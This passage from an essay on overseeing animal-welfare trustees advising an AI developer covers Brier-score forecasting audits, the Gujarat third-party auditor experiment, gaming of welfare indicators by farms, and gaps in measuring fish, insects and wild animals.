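The first trustee's score is (0.1² + 0.8² + 0.3²) / 3, or 0.247, and the second's is (0.4² + 0.5² + 0.4²) / 3, or 0.19. The first trustee was closer on two of the three questions but scored worse because of one confident mistake. Someone who knew nothing about cows and answered 0.5 every time would have scored 0.25, almost the same as the first trustee.

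The Brier score also rewards honesty. If a trustee really believes that an outcome has probability *p* but reports *q*, the score they should expect is:

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

Only the first term on the right depends on what the trustee reports, and it is smallest when *q* equals *p*. A trustee who exaggerates the benefits of a change to get it adopted should therefore expect a worse score.

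Three forecasts are far too few to judge a trustee. Suppose each outcome independently has a 70% chance of happening, and one trustee always forecasts 0.7 while another always forecasts 0.5. After three forecasts, the better-informed trustee would still be behind about 22% of the time. The expected gap between them would reach twice its standard error after about 84 forecasts. A panel that makes ten forecasts a year would need about eight years to reach that number, so trustees should forecast many smaller outcomes, including some that will be clear within weeks. Even 84 forecasts might not be enough, because outcomes on the same farms tend to rise and fall together.

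The auditor should also check the direction of a trustee's errors. The first trustee's forecasts averaged 0.67, but only a third of the outcomes happened, so that trustee was too optimistic. If a trustee were too optimistic only about equipment from a company that had funded their research, the auditor would have reason to suspect capture. If they consistently underestimated the benefits of changes for fish but not for pigs, bias between species would be a more likely explanation. An honest but poorly informed trustee would probably err in both directions.

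Trustees could improve their scores by choosing easy questions, such as whether any cow in the country will be lame next year, so someone other than the trustees should write the questions, and every trustee should answer the same ones. Trustees could also become too cautious and support only small changes with predictable results. To discourage that, the auditor could have trustees forecast the effects of proposals they oppose as well as those they support.

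Forecasts test only beliefs about facts, so a trustee who thinks it is wrong to keep cows at all can score as well as a dairy farmer. An outside body could treat a bad record over many forecasts as one reason to remove a trustee.

### Who hires and pays the auditor

An audit is reliable only if the auditor reports honestly. In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting plants had to submit a yearly report from a private auditor whom they chose and paid. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment with 473 plants, in which they worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative to this arrangement.

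Half the plants, chosen at random, got a new auditing system. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random. The auditors received a fixed fee high enough to cover the cost of taking measurements, paid from a central pool. An independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were.

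Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a pollution reading as within the legal limit. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit, where they would attract less attention than very low ones. Plants often paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost, which suggests that some auditors never took them. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants polluted less.

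Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from choosing more honest people. The old system already required auditors to have technical qualifications and get a new certificate every two years. They could lose the certificate for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Those rules didn't prevent widespread false reporting while plants still hired and paid their auditors, so a term limit alone probably wouldn't be enough for animal welfare auditors.

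The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. An AI developer should probably copy all four. An outside body would assign assessors to farms by lottery, pay them from a fund that neither the developer nor the farms control, and send a second assessor to repeat a fifth of the visits without warning.

Applying the results to animals is still an inference, and repeat visits would work less well. A second instrument can show that an auditor invented a pollution reading, but two honest vets may disagree about whether a cow is limping. Because a single mismatch would prove little, the outside body would have to look for patterns over many visits, such as an assessor who always finds less lameness than colleagues do, or whose figures repeatedly just meet a target. Paying assessors for accuracy would also encourage them to agree with the second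 assessor, which helps only if that assessor is right.

### What an audit can't see

An indicator becomes less useful once people's jobs depend on it. If a trustee's reputation depends on the lameness rate, the trustee may ignore boredom, and farms can quickly improve the figure. Suppose 30 cows in a herd of 100 are lame. If the farmer sends 20 of them to slaughter the day before the audit, the rate falls from 30% to 12.5% (10 lame cows in a herd of 80), even though the remaining cows are as lame as before.

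Auditors can make this harder by drawing a few indicators at random from a long list after the year is over, so that nobody knows in advance which ones will count. They should also publish how many animals left the herd, at what age and why.

No indicator can settle whether killing an animal wronged it. A dead cow has no welfare to measure, so average welfare can rise when a farmer kills the animals that were suffering most. Killing may be a kindness to an animal in severe pain with no hope of recovery. But a healthy young pig also drops out of the data when it is slaughtered, so an audit should report the number of animals killed alongside the welfare results.

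Measurement works best for large farm animals that people can watch one at a time. A salmon cage may hold tens of thousands of fish in murky water, and those filmed near the surface may not be typical. For insects, scientists still disagree about which behaviours indicate suffering, if any do. A wild mouse that starves or is killed by an owl usually disappears before anyone can examine it, so observers mostly see the survivors. Welfare ranges can't fill this gap, because they don't show how a particular shrimp is doing.

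If auditors scored trustees only on measurable outcomes, trustees would have a reason to spend their time on cows, pigs and hens, which already get more attention than fish and insects. Auditors should list every group of animals that the AI affects and write "not measured" next to the ones without welfare data. The developer could then fund research on the largest gaps. Trustees could still forecast cruder outcomes for the unmeasured groups, such as the number of fish that die in a cage before harvest.

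The hardest limit is that somebody has to choose the indicators. *Animal based measures for the assessment of welfare state* (2003) asked experts which observations mattered most, and they ranked lameness first for dairy cattle and pigs and feather condition first for hens. Those are reasonable choices, and *Selection of parameters for on-farm welfare assessment protocols in cattle and buffalo* (2003) also lists lameness among the measures ready for use. But experts who cared more about freedom than injury might have ranked time outdoors first, and the same farm could score high on one list and low on the other.

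Someone also has to decide how much lameness is too much. In *Assessment of the welfare of dairy cattle using animal-based measurements*, Whay, Main and colleagues (2003) gave 50 experts the results from 53 English dairy farms and asked at what level each problem needed action. More than three-quarters of the experts thought that at least 42 of the farms needed to reduce lameness. Most farmers in the later British study didn't consider lameness a major problem in their herds. More precise measurement would help farmers see how many cows are lame, but it wouldn't settle how many a farm should tolerate.

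The people who choose the indicators and targets are therefore also acting as trustees, and can be biased or captured like any others. The trustees under audit shouldn't choose their own tests. A separate group could choose them before anyone makes forecasts, and farmers, animal scientists and advocates could each add an indicator but not remove anyone else's.
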